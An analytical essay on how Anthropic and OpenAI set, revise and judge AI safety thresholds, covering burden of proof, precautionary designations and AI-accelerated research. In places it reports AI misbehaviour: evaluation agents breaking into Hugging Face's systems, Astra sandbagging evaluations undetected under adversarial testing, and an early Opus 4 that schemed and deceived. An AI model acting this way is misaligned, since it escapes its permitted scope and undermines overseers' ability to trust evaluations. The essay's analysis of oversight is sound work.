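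Karnofsky says this success did not require an ironclad promise, because companies try to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard they set themselves. But a company that can lower its standard without criticism has little to be embarrassed about. He would like readers to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that change is bad, but this would also reduce the pressure on the company to meet its standard.

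In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that if Anthropic was not going to keep its commitments, it was right to say so in advance, which he thinks is far better than changing the policy just before a release. But he argues that people relied on those commitments, and that breaking them makes it harder for companies and governments to trust one another later. He thinks part of the old policy's value came from Anthropic treating any breach as serious.

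Oliver Habryka, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic should never have published it. He therefore supports abandoning it, but still wants the company held accountable for breaking its promise. Neither he nor Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic should pause just because it once said it would.

The two sides also disagree about what the original promise was. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments, though he accepts that the company was responsible for giving the impression of a stronger commitment. A commenter on the forum copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that Anthropic employees almost always described the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. If so, the written exception was of little use to people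 who had heard only the promise.

The objection about rivals is strong, but it applies mainly to the consequence in the table. A developer that will not promise to stop can still name its test, scoring method and decision rule in advance. It can also promise that if a model crosses the threshold, it will announce the result publicly, arrange an outside review and put in place the best safeguards it can build within three months. A milder consequence would also reduce the pressure on staff to find that the model is safe. Such a rule offers less protection than a promise to halt, but it would be harder to reinterpret than Anthropic's new standard for the industry, under which developers should make "a strong argument" that their models will not cause catastrophic harm.

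### Exceptions for rivals

A developer can also write its exception for rivals into the rule from the start. METR recommended this in a 2023 post that Karnofsky quotes, and Anthropic and OpenAI later adopted versions of it.

| Rule | When the exception applies | What the developer may do | What it must do in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's advice, 2023 | Risks from others' scaling are unacceptably high, and the developer has tried every other way to prevent them | Continue scaling in some cases | Tell staff, its board and governments that its own scaling is no longer safe |
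| Anthropic, version 2 | A rival passes or is about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards and seriously endangers the world | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases an equally capable model without comparable safeguards | Adjust its safeguards | Announce the change, judge that overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival |

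OpenAI's exception is in one way the easiest to check, because outsiders can see when a rival releases a model. It is harder to tell whether the rival's safeguards are comparable, and OpenAI makes that judgement itself.

The condition that OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival limits how far its safeguards can fall, but only slightly if the rival's are weak. Suppose three developers have safeguards that stop 99, 95 and 60 percent of misuse attempts. If the first two have the same exception as OpenAI, this condition alone would let both drop to 61 percent. They would also have to judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, but they might do so on the grounds that attackers would use the weakest model anyway.

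Under version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would meet its own standard unless a rival's conduct justified an exception. Under version 3.0, it will follow the industry recommendations only when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. Mowshowitz objects that this allows Anthropic to reach a dangerous threshold first, when its model would add a large risk, whereas under the old exception, a rival would already have created most of the danger. Version 3.4, which Anthropic adopted in July 2026, still has an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do.

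### Shared thresholds

If all leading developers observed the same threshold, the objection about rivals would largely disappear, because a company that stopped there would not fall behind the others. Developers that were all willing to stop if the others did would need an agreement and a way to check compliance, but if even one would rather race regardless, someone would also have to enforce the agreement.

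Anthropic and Karnofsky describe this situation differently. In its policy, Anthropic attributes the new approach to "a collective action problem", which suggests that coordination could help. Karnofsky writes that he does not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem and does not find it plausible that the rest of the industry would slow down in the same way.

Events later in 2026 gave some support to the more hopeful view. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to pace their progress, and several rivals agreed. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the older frameworks focused mainly on releasing finished models and that developers now needed rules for training. He said OpenAI had begun writing safety cases (structured arguments that an activity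 is safe enough) before major training runs, and added that competitive pressure should not "justify recklessness". However, these were statements of intent, and none set a common limit.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree not to pass common limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning. The limits would depend on perplexity and other measurements.

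Pachocki gives a log-perplexity (the exponent in the formula for perplexity) of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI started getting groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems when it used a model at about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He does not propose a number for a limit, though that range might seem a natural choice.

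A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed shared thresholds in a company post. They wrote that the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on whether developers can monitor their models. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it calls "a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. The pause suggests that a company will sometimes stop alone for a limited time, but OpenAI's complaint about the cost supports Anthropic's view that a company can't be expected to do so indefinitely.

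The proposal had some early support. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure for setting limits. Microsoft published a score of 0.819 for one of its models, which is directly comparable with OpenAI's because Microsoft used the same test data and the same method of dividing text into fragments. Most other companies could not do the same. Anthropic had not published a score. Mowshowitz suggests that legal restrictions following its stock market listing may have made publication difficult until mid-December.

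Mowshowitz points out that in OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.2 had a perplexity score similar to GPT-4's, even though it came almost three years later and was far more capable. A perplexity limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have missed nearly all of that progress. Developers would also need limits on other measurements, and would have to agree on how to combine them.

OpenAI's proposal leaves most of the items in the earlier table open. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that Pachocki did not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called the plan "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. Anthropic has been clearer about who should decide. In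 version 3.0, it recommends that third parties determine which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. It suggests that independent auditors or standards bodies could begin this work before governments require it.

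## Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed

Developers decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold, and will do so until auditors or standards bodies take over. The evidence is often inconclusive, so developers also need a rule for what to do when they are unsure.

### Two burdens of proof

In law, the burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. A developer can place this burden on those who think a model is dangerous, by acting only if tests show that the model has crossed the threshold, or on those who want to release the model, by acting unless tests show that it has not.

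In the earlier example, thirty novices attacked a replica of a utility's network with the model's help, and four took over the controls. Suppose the developer decides that a model is over the threshold if at least 20 percent of novices succeed with it, and accepts a 5 percent chance of error. If a model's true success rate were exactly 20 percent, two or fewer successes among thirty volunteers would occur less than 5 percent of the time, and so would eleven or more. The developer can therefore rule out a crossing if two or fewer volunteers succeed, and conclude that the model has crossed the threshold if eleven or more do. Any result from three to ten is inconclusive, including the four successes in this example.

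| Evidence | Act only if a crossing is shown | Act unless a crossing is ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| The model has passed the alert threshold, and the trial has not begun | No new safeguards | New safeguards |
| 1 of 30 novices succeeds | No new safeguards | No new safeguards |
| 4 of 30 succeed | No new safeguards | New safeguards |
| 12 of 30 succeed | New safeguards | New safeguards |

The choice of rule also affects the developer's incentive to run a large trial. Using 300 volunteers narrows the inconclusive range from 10–33 percent to roughly 16–24 percent. With thirteen or fewer, the developer could not rule out a crossing even if everyone failed, because a model at the 20 percent threshold would produce that result at least 5 percent of the time (0.8^13 ≈ 0.055). A developer that must rule out a crossing therefore has good reason to pay for a large trial, while one that acts only on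 proof of a crossing has little. Poor elicitation can still mislead the developer under either rule.

A July 2026 incident at OpenAI shows the risk of assuming that a model is weak. Agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

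OpenAI has since adopted the opposite assumption for its monitoring, as its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes. When the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

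### Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its level 3 safeguards as a "precautionary and provisional action". It said it had not determined whether the model had definitively passed the threshold that required them. The safeguards included classifiers for dangerous content about weapons, better detection of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), and stronger protection for the model's weights.

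Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, largely because of internal tests of how well it could help with biological weapons. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told *Time* that the model had advised novices on producing such weapons more effectively than earlier models had, as Garrison Lovely (2025) recounts in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Kaplan also said the company's modelling suggested that someone might be able to use Opus 4 to make a virus like the one that causes COVID, or a more dangerous flu.

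Neither finding shows that the model crossed the threshold. Anthropic's baseline was the online resources available in 2023, and a model can be better than its predecessors and still add little to those resources. Kaplan said only that the worst outcome might be possible. Later evidence, including the randomised trial of mid-2025 models, did not settle the question.

Anthropic said it had ruled out any need for its level 4 safeguards. It therefore applied the same burden of proof at two levels and reached different answers. Outsiders would struggle to check the level 4 answer because, as Lovely points out, the published policy described the level 4 capabilities only in general terms, without detailed warning tests.

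Some readers struggled to distinguish a model that had reached level 3 from one that Anthropic treated as if it had. One commenter on Lovely's article asked whether the distinction meant that Anthropic had not technically broken an early promise, which it had since revised, to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. The question was fair, because if a commitment takes effect when a model reaches a level, a company can leave open whether the commitment applies by never deciding whether the model has reached that level.

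Lovely objects that Anthropic judges its own compliance and risks only its reputation if it falls short. He also credits the company with adding substantial protections without being sure they were needed. Anthropic reserved the option of removing them and returning Opus 4 to level 2 if further tests showed the model was below the threshold.

### OpenAI's cybersecurity levels in 2026

OpenAI's precautionary designations for cybersecurity began with High, the lower of its two thresholds. A model reaches High if it could develop working zero-day exploits for remote attacks on well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. OpenAI announced that it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach this threshold. In February 2026 it treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High for the first time, and again presented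 the step as a precaution. Critics later disputed the model's safeguards.

That description of High is already close to Critical. A model that can break into well-defended systems through unknown flaws has much of what Critical requires. The main differences are how many systems it can break into and how little human help it needs, so evaluators choosing between the two levels have to measure both and can't rely on a single impressive exploit.

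OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI had come to this conclusion the night before, based on strong results from a few days of internal evaluations, together with expert assessments. It described the results as preliminary. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High.

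Twenty-five days later, after collecting more direct evidence, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. That score was weak evidence that Astra met the threshold, which concerns unknown flaws. OpenAI also worried about contamination, meaning that Astra might have seen the test material in training. OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On these, Astra managed to run code of its choice far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing much less text.

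During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that were not publicly known. Doing so is close to the ability the threshold describes, although the test was not designed to look for it. Security experts also had Astra break into a hardened browser and operating system, and OpenAI based its decision on all of this evidence.

In October OpenAI placed a second model, GPT-6.1 Terra, at the same level and released it with the protections it had built for Astra. Terra is a cheap model for high-volume work, and OpenAI gives reading invoices as an example. Help Net Security reports Terra's scores for office work and coding but no results for finding or exploiting flaws, so its readers can't compare the evidence behind the two models' designations.

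### What Critical required and what OpenAI did

Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, if a model reached Critical, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. The document sets out security practices and examples of safeguards for High, but none for Critical. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

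| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's judgement | What OpenAI reports having done |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical for Astra | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls; began monitoring all use of Astra with tools |
| 18 August | Unchanged | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training; kept its largest planned run on hold; continued smaller runs |
| 28 August | Unchanged | Restarted the large run under new safety and security requirements |
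| 1 September | Astra meets Critical | Judged the safeguards sufficient for release; still held back some small experimental runs |
| 3 September | Unchanged | Released Astra |
| October | GPT-6.1 Terra meets Critical | Released Terra with Astra's protections |

The paused training was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful work. Individual projects also had to stop until they met the new requirements. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that staff could not proceed with their workloads for "as long as it takes to get there", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

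These were substantial restrictions, but OpenAI did not halt all development of Astra. Whether it should have depends partly on when the duty to halt took effect. If the duty began with the formal designation on 1 September, OpenAI could say that it already had adequate safeguards and so no longer had a reason to stop. If it began on 7 August, OpenAI had to specify a Critical standard before continuing even the smaller training runs. The framework somewhat supports the earlier date, because it requires extra safeguards during development for models "forecasted to reach" Critical. But it ties the halt to the threshold itself and does not cover cases where OpenAI cannot rule out a crossing.

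It is also unclear what OpenAI had to do to "specify" its safeguards. It defined stricter requirements internally, and in August and September it publicly described many of them, including isolated networks, encryption of the model's weights and constant monitoring. OpenAI could argue that this was enough, but outsiders would need a document that sets out the Critical standard to check, and OpenAI's posts don't present the measures as that standard. Based on the public record, OpenAI has a stronger case that it served the rule's purpose than that it followed the rule's wording.

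It is also unclear how much of the slowdown the threshold caused. In August OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both Astra and the Hugging Face breach. On 1 September it wrote that it had paused training for two weeks after the breach to harden its infrastructure. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, links the later pause in September to a series of security incidents. These pauses show that OpenAI will interrupt training after a security incident, but they are weaker evidence that it would do so because of a test result alone.

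After the designation, OpenAI also had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough, which again raises the question of burden of proof. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and decoy targets that they could attack instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the framework has no figure for what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it says so little about the required level of assurance.

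A perfect score on a decoy test can also be interpreted in more than one way. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to state that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

### The announced rewrite

On 18 August OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards in training as well as deployment. There is no sign that it had published the new version by late November. On 28 September OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework" to codify its new practices. In October, Help Net Security used the Preparedness Framework's April 2025 text to explain Terra's designation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is a separate document that covers legal compliance, not the promised update.

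OpenAI placed two models at Critical under a framework that it had expected to update before it classified the first one. It did not break a promise, because it had only stated an expectation, and its commitment to review the framework at least once a year does not require it to publish a new version. But the update would have been the natural place to define the Critical standard.

Parts of the new approach are public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to customers. OpenAI also thinks it should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which it calls an "aspirational north star". Such a rule would put the burden of proof on the people who want to continue training,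 even if no test result had yet caused alarm.

OpenAI's November proposal would similarly require companies across the industry to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a defined threshold, InfoCom reports. It leaves open how anyone would enforce this and what role governments would have.

### Who makes the decision

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, makes the first judgement. It receives a report on the model's test results and may find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper testing. If the automated tests stay below their cutoffs, the group may recommend no further action. OpenAI's framework does not list "cannot rule out" as a possible finding, but it does not present the list as complete.

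The group can only make recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision, and the board can reverse it. The group's warnings therefore take effect only if the executives who want to release the model accept them or the board intervenes.

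The staff who produce the evidence also matter. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, just before the Astra decision. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

Anthropic also judges its own models. In May 2025 its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable. This process gives directors some control over the rules but gives no outsider a vote on whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

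Outside evaluators' advice does not bind either company. A commenter on Lovely's article points out that Apollo Research advised Anthropic against deploying an early version of Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived so often, and that Anthropic did not hire Apollo again to test the final version. The final model may well have behaved better, but Apollo could not confirm that.

### The gains and costs of a precautionary designation

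A precautionary designation lets a developer act while people are still arguing about the evidence. OpenAI announced restrictions on Astra within a day of its first conclusion, but needed more than three weeks to reach a firm one. If it had waited for the firm conclusion, some work might have continued under weaker controls. Staff may also find it easier to admit that they cannot rule out a danger than to declare that their own company's product is dangerous.

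Caution can waste computing and disrupt useful work if the model turns out to be harmless. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds computing equal to roughly 20 percent of the monitored model use. It also warned Astra's users that the safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including the defense of computer systems.

Outsiders may also never learn whether the model crossed the threshold. They got an answer for Astra in less than four weeks but did not get one for Opus 4, so they cannot tell whether Anthropic's tests gave a true warning or a false alarm, or whether Anthropic set the threshold sensibly. That information would have helped other developers choose tests and thresholds.

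Ruling out that a model has crossed a threshold is likely to become harder. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors in tests, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught. OpenAI found this only under these adversarial conditions, and its other tests suggested that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But if developers cannot trust low scores, the cautious rule may lead them to give every new model a precautionary designation, which would then no longer distinguish the most dangerous models.

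A developer could reduce these problems by giving the designation a time limit. It might allow itself 90 days to run tests named in advance. If it still could not rule out a crossing, it would treat the model as over the threshold for every purpose, including any promise to halt development or to define the next level. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for monitoring alerts works similarly. The developer would sometimes restrict a harmless model for longer than necessary, but it could no longer avoid its commitments by leaving the question open.

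## A worked case: Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met one of its thresholds, for the use of AI to speed up AI research, but did not name any model that had crossed it. If each model helps build the next one sooner, dangerous abilities could appear faster than a company can test for them or prepare safeguards. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help.

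### From one researcher to the whole company

Under its spring 2025 threshold, Anthropic would strengthen its protections if a model could fully automate the role of an entry-level Anthropic researcher or speed up scaling too much, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*.

Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026 with version 3.0, which also dropped the promise to pause training. Versions 3.1 and 3.2 followed in April, 3.3 in May and 3.4 on 8 July. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the definitions also changed from simpler statements to more specific ones, and finds the new wording on AI research harder to parse but acceptable.

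Version 3.4 covers AI systems that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. Weapons development, robotics and energy are among its examples, but for now Anthropic assesses only AI research, where models are probably strongest and progress is easier to measure. It considers the threshold met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

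- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. It compares this with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and with the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or general productivity.
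- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

Doubling the pace of progress means making two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, training compute normally triples in a year and better algorithms triple what each unit of compute achieves, for a ninefold increase in effective compute. These gains multiply, so doubling the pace means a 9 × 9 = 81-fold increase in one year. If compute still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which would normally take three years. AI that speeds up research on algorithms but cannot supply more chips therefore has to triple the pace of that research to double the overall pace of progress.

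The policy also distinguishes the pace of progress from researchers' productivity. Suppose the pace grows as research labour to the power 0.3 (an invented exponent) while compute grows as before. Doubling the pace would then take about ten times as much labour (2^(1/0.3)), so a company whose researchers each do three times as much work could still be far from the threshold.

The phrase "observe or expect" lets Anthropic declare the threshold met before the faster progress shows up in finished models. But the definition doesn't specify a time frame for the doubling or a required level of confidence. One forecaster might declare the threshold met at a 50 percent chance of a doubling within a year, and another might wait for 90 percent. The text is also inconsistent about causes. It introduces the second case as acceleration that "likely" relates to automation, but the detailed conditions require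 only a plausible link.

Anthropic made the first case harder to meet than the 2025 criterion, since a model that could do only an entry-level researcher's job would no longer be enough. The company was already using AI heavily in its research, so a sceptic could see this as raising the threshold as the company approached it. Anthropic calls the policy a living document and says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. The new text has an advantage over a test based on one job, because a model that cannot replace any single researcher might still make all of them much faster, and the risk comes from the faster progress.

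### Why Anthropic turned to staff surveys

Tests made of research tasks can rule out the first case as long as models fail them. A model that cannot fix a training program or design a simple experiment cannot replace the people who do this work daily. In a forum post about one Claude system card (the report a developer publishes with a model), wunan pointed out that all of Anthropic's AI research tests were close to saturation (*wunan's Shortform*). By August 2026 the company's best task-based tests had saturated, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but was less confident in that rating than before.

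Scores still had room to rise on one test, which measures how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz reports scores of 54.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, 50.3 percent for Mythos 5 and 62.8 percent for an unreleased system called Model 2. But on the company's general capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, or about a month of progress. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates Model 2's capability because Anthropic built the model for internal work. Even a perfect test of this kind would address only the first case, because it measures what a model can do and not how fast the company is progressing.

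For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied on a survey of staff who used the model. It cited the results in its February 2026 risk report to support its view that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research. METR, an outside organization that had seen some non-public material, published its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* in May and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

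METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Too few people took part, the questions allowed only coarse answers, and their framing could have influenced the replies. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR's earlier research had shown that people are bad at judging how AI affects their own work. More seriously, the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before fully automating it.

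The small sample matters even if everyone answers honestly. Suppose 20 randomly chosen employees answer a question and none of them thinks the model could replace a junior colleague. As many as 14 percent of all staff could still think so, since a sample of 20 would miss them all about one time in twenty. Those employees might work in the areas where the model is strongest.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. METR's own evaluations indicated that the model could not do the research, and nobody had publicly reported it automating an important field. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but METR would likely have disagreed with it based on the report's evidence alone. METR recommended larger surveys with better questions, and measurements that would give earlier warning.

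Staff estimates later rose steeply. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that in March 2026, 130 employees gave a median estimate that Mythos Preview increased their output fourfold, which Anthropic itself considered somewhat high. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, users of the most capable internal model put their productivity at about twelve times what it would be without AI, double the gain that staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These later answers came from informal polls on the company's Slack. METR called them very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same amount. The rise from four to twelve could still mean something if the same people exaggerated to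 the same degree each time, but the surveys differed in who took part and how.

Code volume seems more objective but has a similar weakness. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree with this estimate, which assumes that the new code is as good and concise as the old. Even if he is right, the threshold may not have been met, because it requires progress to double, and that may take a much larger increase in output.

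### Computing the rate of progress

To measure progress directly, Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI created to combine many benchmarks into one score. The index relies on item response theory, a method that exam designers use to compare people who took different tests. In a common form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

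1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. Fitting all the results together gives every model a value of C on the same scale, even if no two models took the same set of tests. Anthropic's version includes about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Because so few tests link it to the public index, scores on the two are not directly comparable.

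The analyst then plots the models' scores against time and fits two straight lines that meet at a bend. If the bend is at time T, the fitted score is

a + b₁t before T, and a + b₁T + b₂(t − T) after it.

The acceleration is b₂/b₁, the later slope divided by the earlier one. For example, a hypothetical index that rose 12 points a year before the bend and 22.8 points a year afterwards would have an acceleration of 1.9.

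METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. They dated the bend to October 2025 and estimated a ratio of 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the ratio to 1.4.

| Estimate | Ratio | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
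| Anthropic's public risk report, August 2026 | Less than 2 | Leading indicators up to 15 July |
| METR's calculation from the private version | 1.97 | Anthropic's own unpublished figures |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 | Anthropic's estimate of its speed-up |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | Index scores without the newest unreleased models |
| METR, November | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Index scores with those models |
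| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (perhaps 1.3 or 3) | All the evidence, much of it redacted |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher (1.9 rather than 1.7) because it included new models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could still be read as showing a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. The unreleased models make that reading hard to defend. An outsider with only the public scores could therefore have missed the acceleration without making an analytical mistake.

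A one-time jump and a lasting change of pace can look alike at first. If an index normally gains 12 points a year and one breakthrough adds 9, the index gains 21 points that year, or 1.75 times the usual amount, even if the pace returns to normal immediately. The earlier analysis *Over eight months of progress in two* raised the question of which of the two explained Mythos Preview's scores, which it considered too high for the time since the previous model. No one can answer that question until more models follow.

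This makes the slope a lagging indicator. Suppose the same index goes from rising one point a month to rising two. After three months the company has made six months of normal progress, but its newest model is only three points above the old trend. If a single score can easily be off by three points, nobody can yet tell the faster pace from measurement error.

The estimate could also be too high or too low for reasons that more models would not fix. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. In the invented example, a normal pace of 15 points a year instead of 12 would reduce the ratio from 1.9 to about 1.5. But the estimate describes the recent past, so it would be too low for the near future if automation kept spreading.

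In its August statement, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2", which was its threshold. According to Zinner, METR reviewed that part of the report with access to the unredacted version and calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but few readers would have guessed how close the figure was to 2. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration and considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that it had not.

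This measurement is too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Anthropic acted on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the biological weapons threshold. Under the same rule, the August figures would have been enough to require action. But the policy treats the AI research threshold as met only if Anthropic determines that it is, so an inconclusive result does not require the company to do anything new.

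### How much of the acceleration came from AI

The definition also requires a judgement about what caused the acceleration, which can't be read from the slope. METR made this judgement largely by elimination. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a summary of the METR report, that a wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace. METR's best guess, with a lot of uncertainty, was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026.

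Anthropic had given a similar account in August. It was fairly confident that causes other than AI had produced the speed-up in 2025, but believed its models had been a key factor in keeping progress fast since then. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

Whether Anthropic met the threshold on observed progress could depend on how much of the speedup is attributed to AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as it was before October 2025, and AI accounts for 80 percent of the additional 0.9, then progress without AI would have been about 1.18 times as fast. The policy compares the actual pace with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions. On that reading, the speedup is 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6, which is well short of a doubling. Measured against the pace before October 2025, it is 1.9, which is just short of a doubling. Ajeya Cotra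 of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, concluded from the METR report and the policy that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

METR's evidence on the last condition, that further acceleration is likely, was also incomplete. METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months. But it was not confident in this finding, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and makes few fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that this would soon change.

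### The wording of the prospectus

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR did this work. In its prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, the company warned investors that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its rate of development until after the acceleration had occurred.

In an amendment on 2 November, Anthropic added that this had already happened. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes the company as basing this forecast on internal estimates and on expectations for future models, not current ones. At that point Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, according to UA.News's *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

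Three days later, METR published its assessment. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised a company report "in the coming weeks" on the speed of progress and where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

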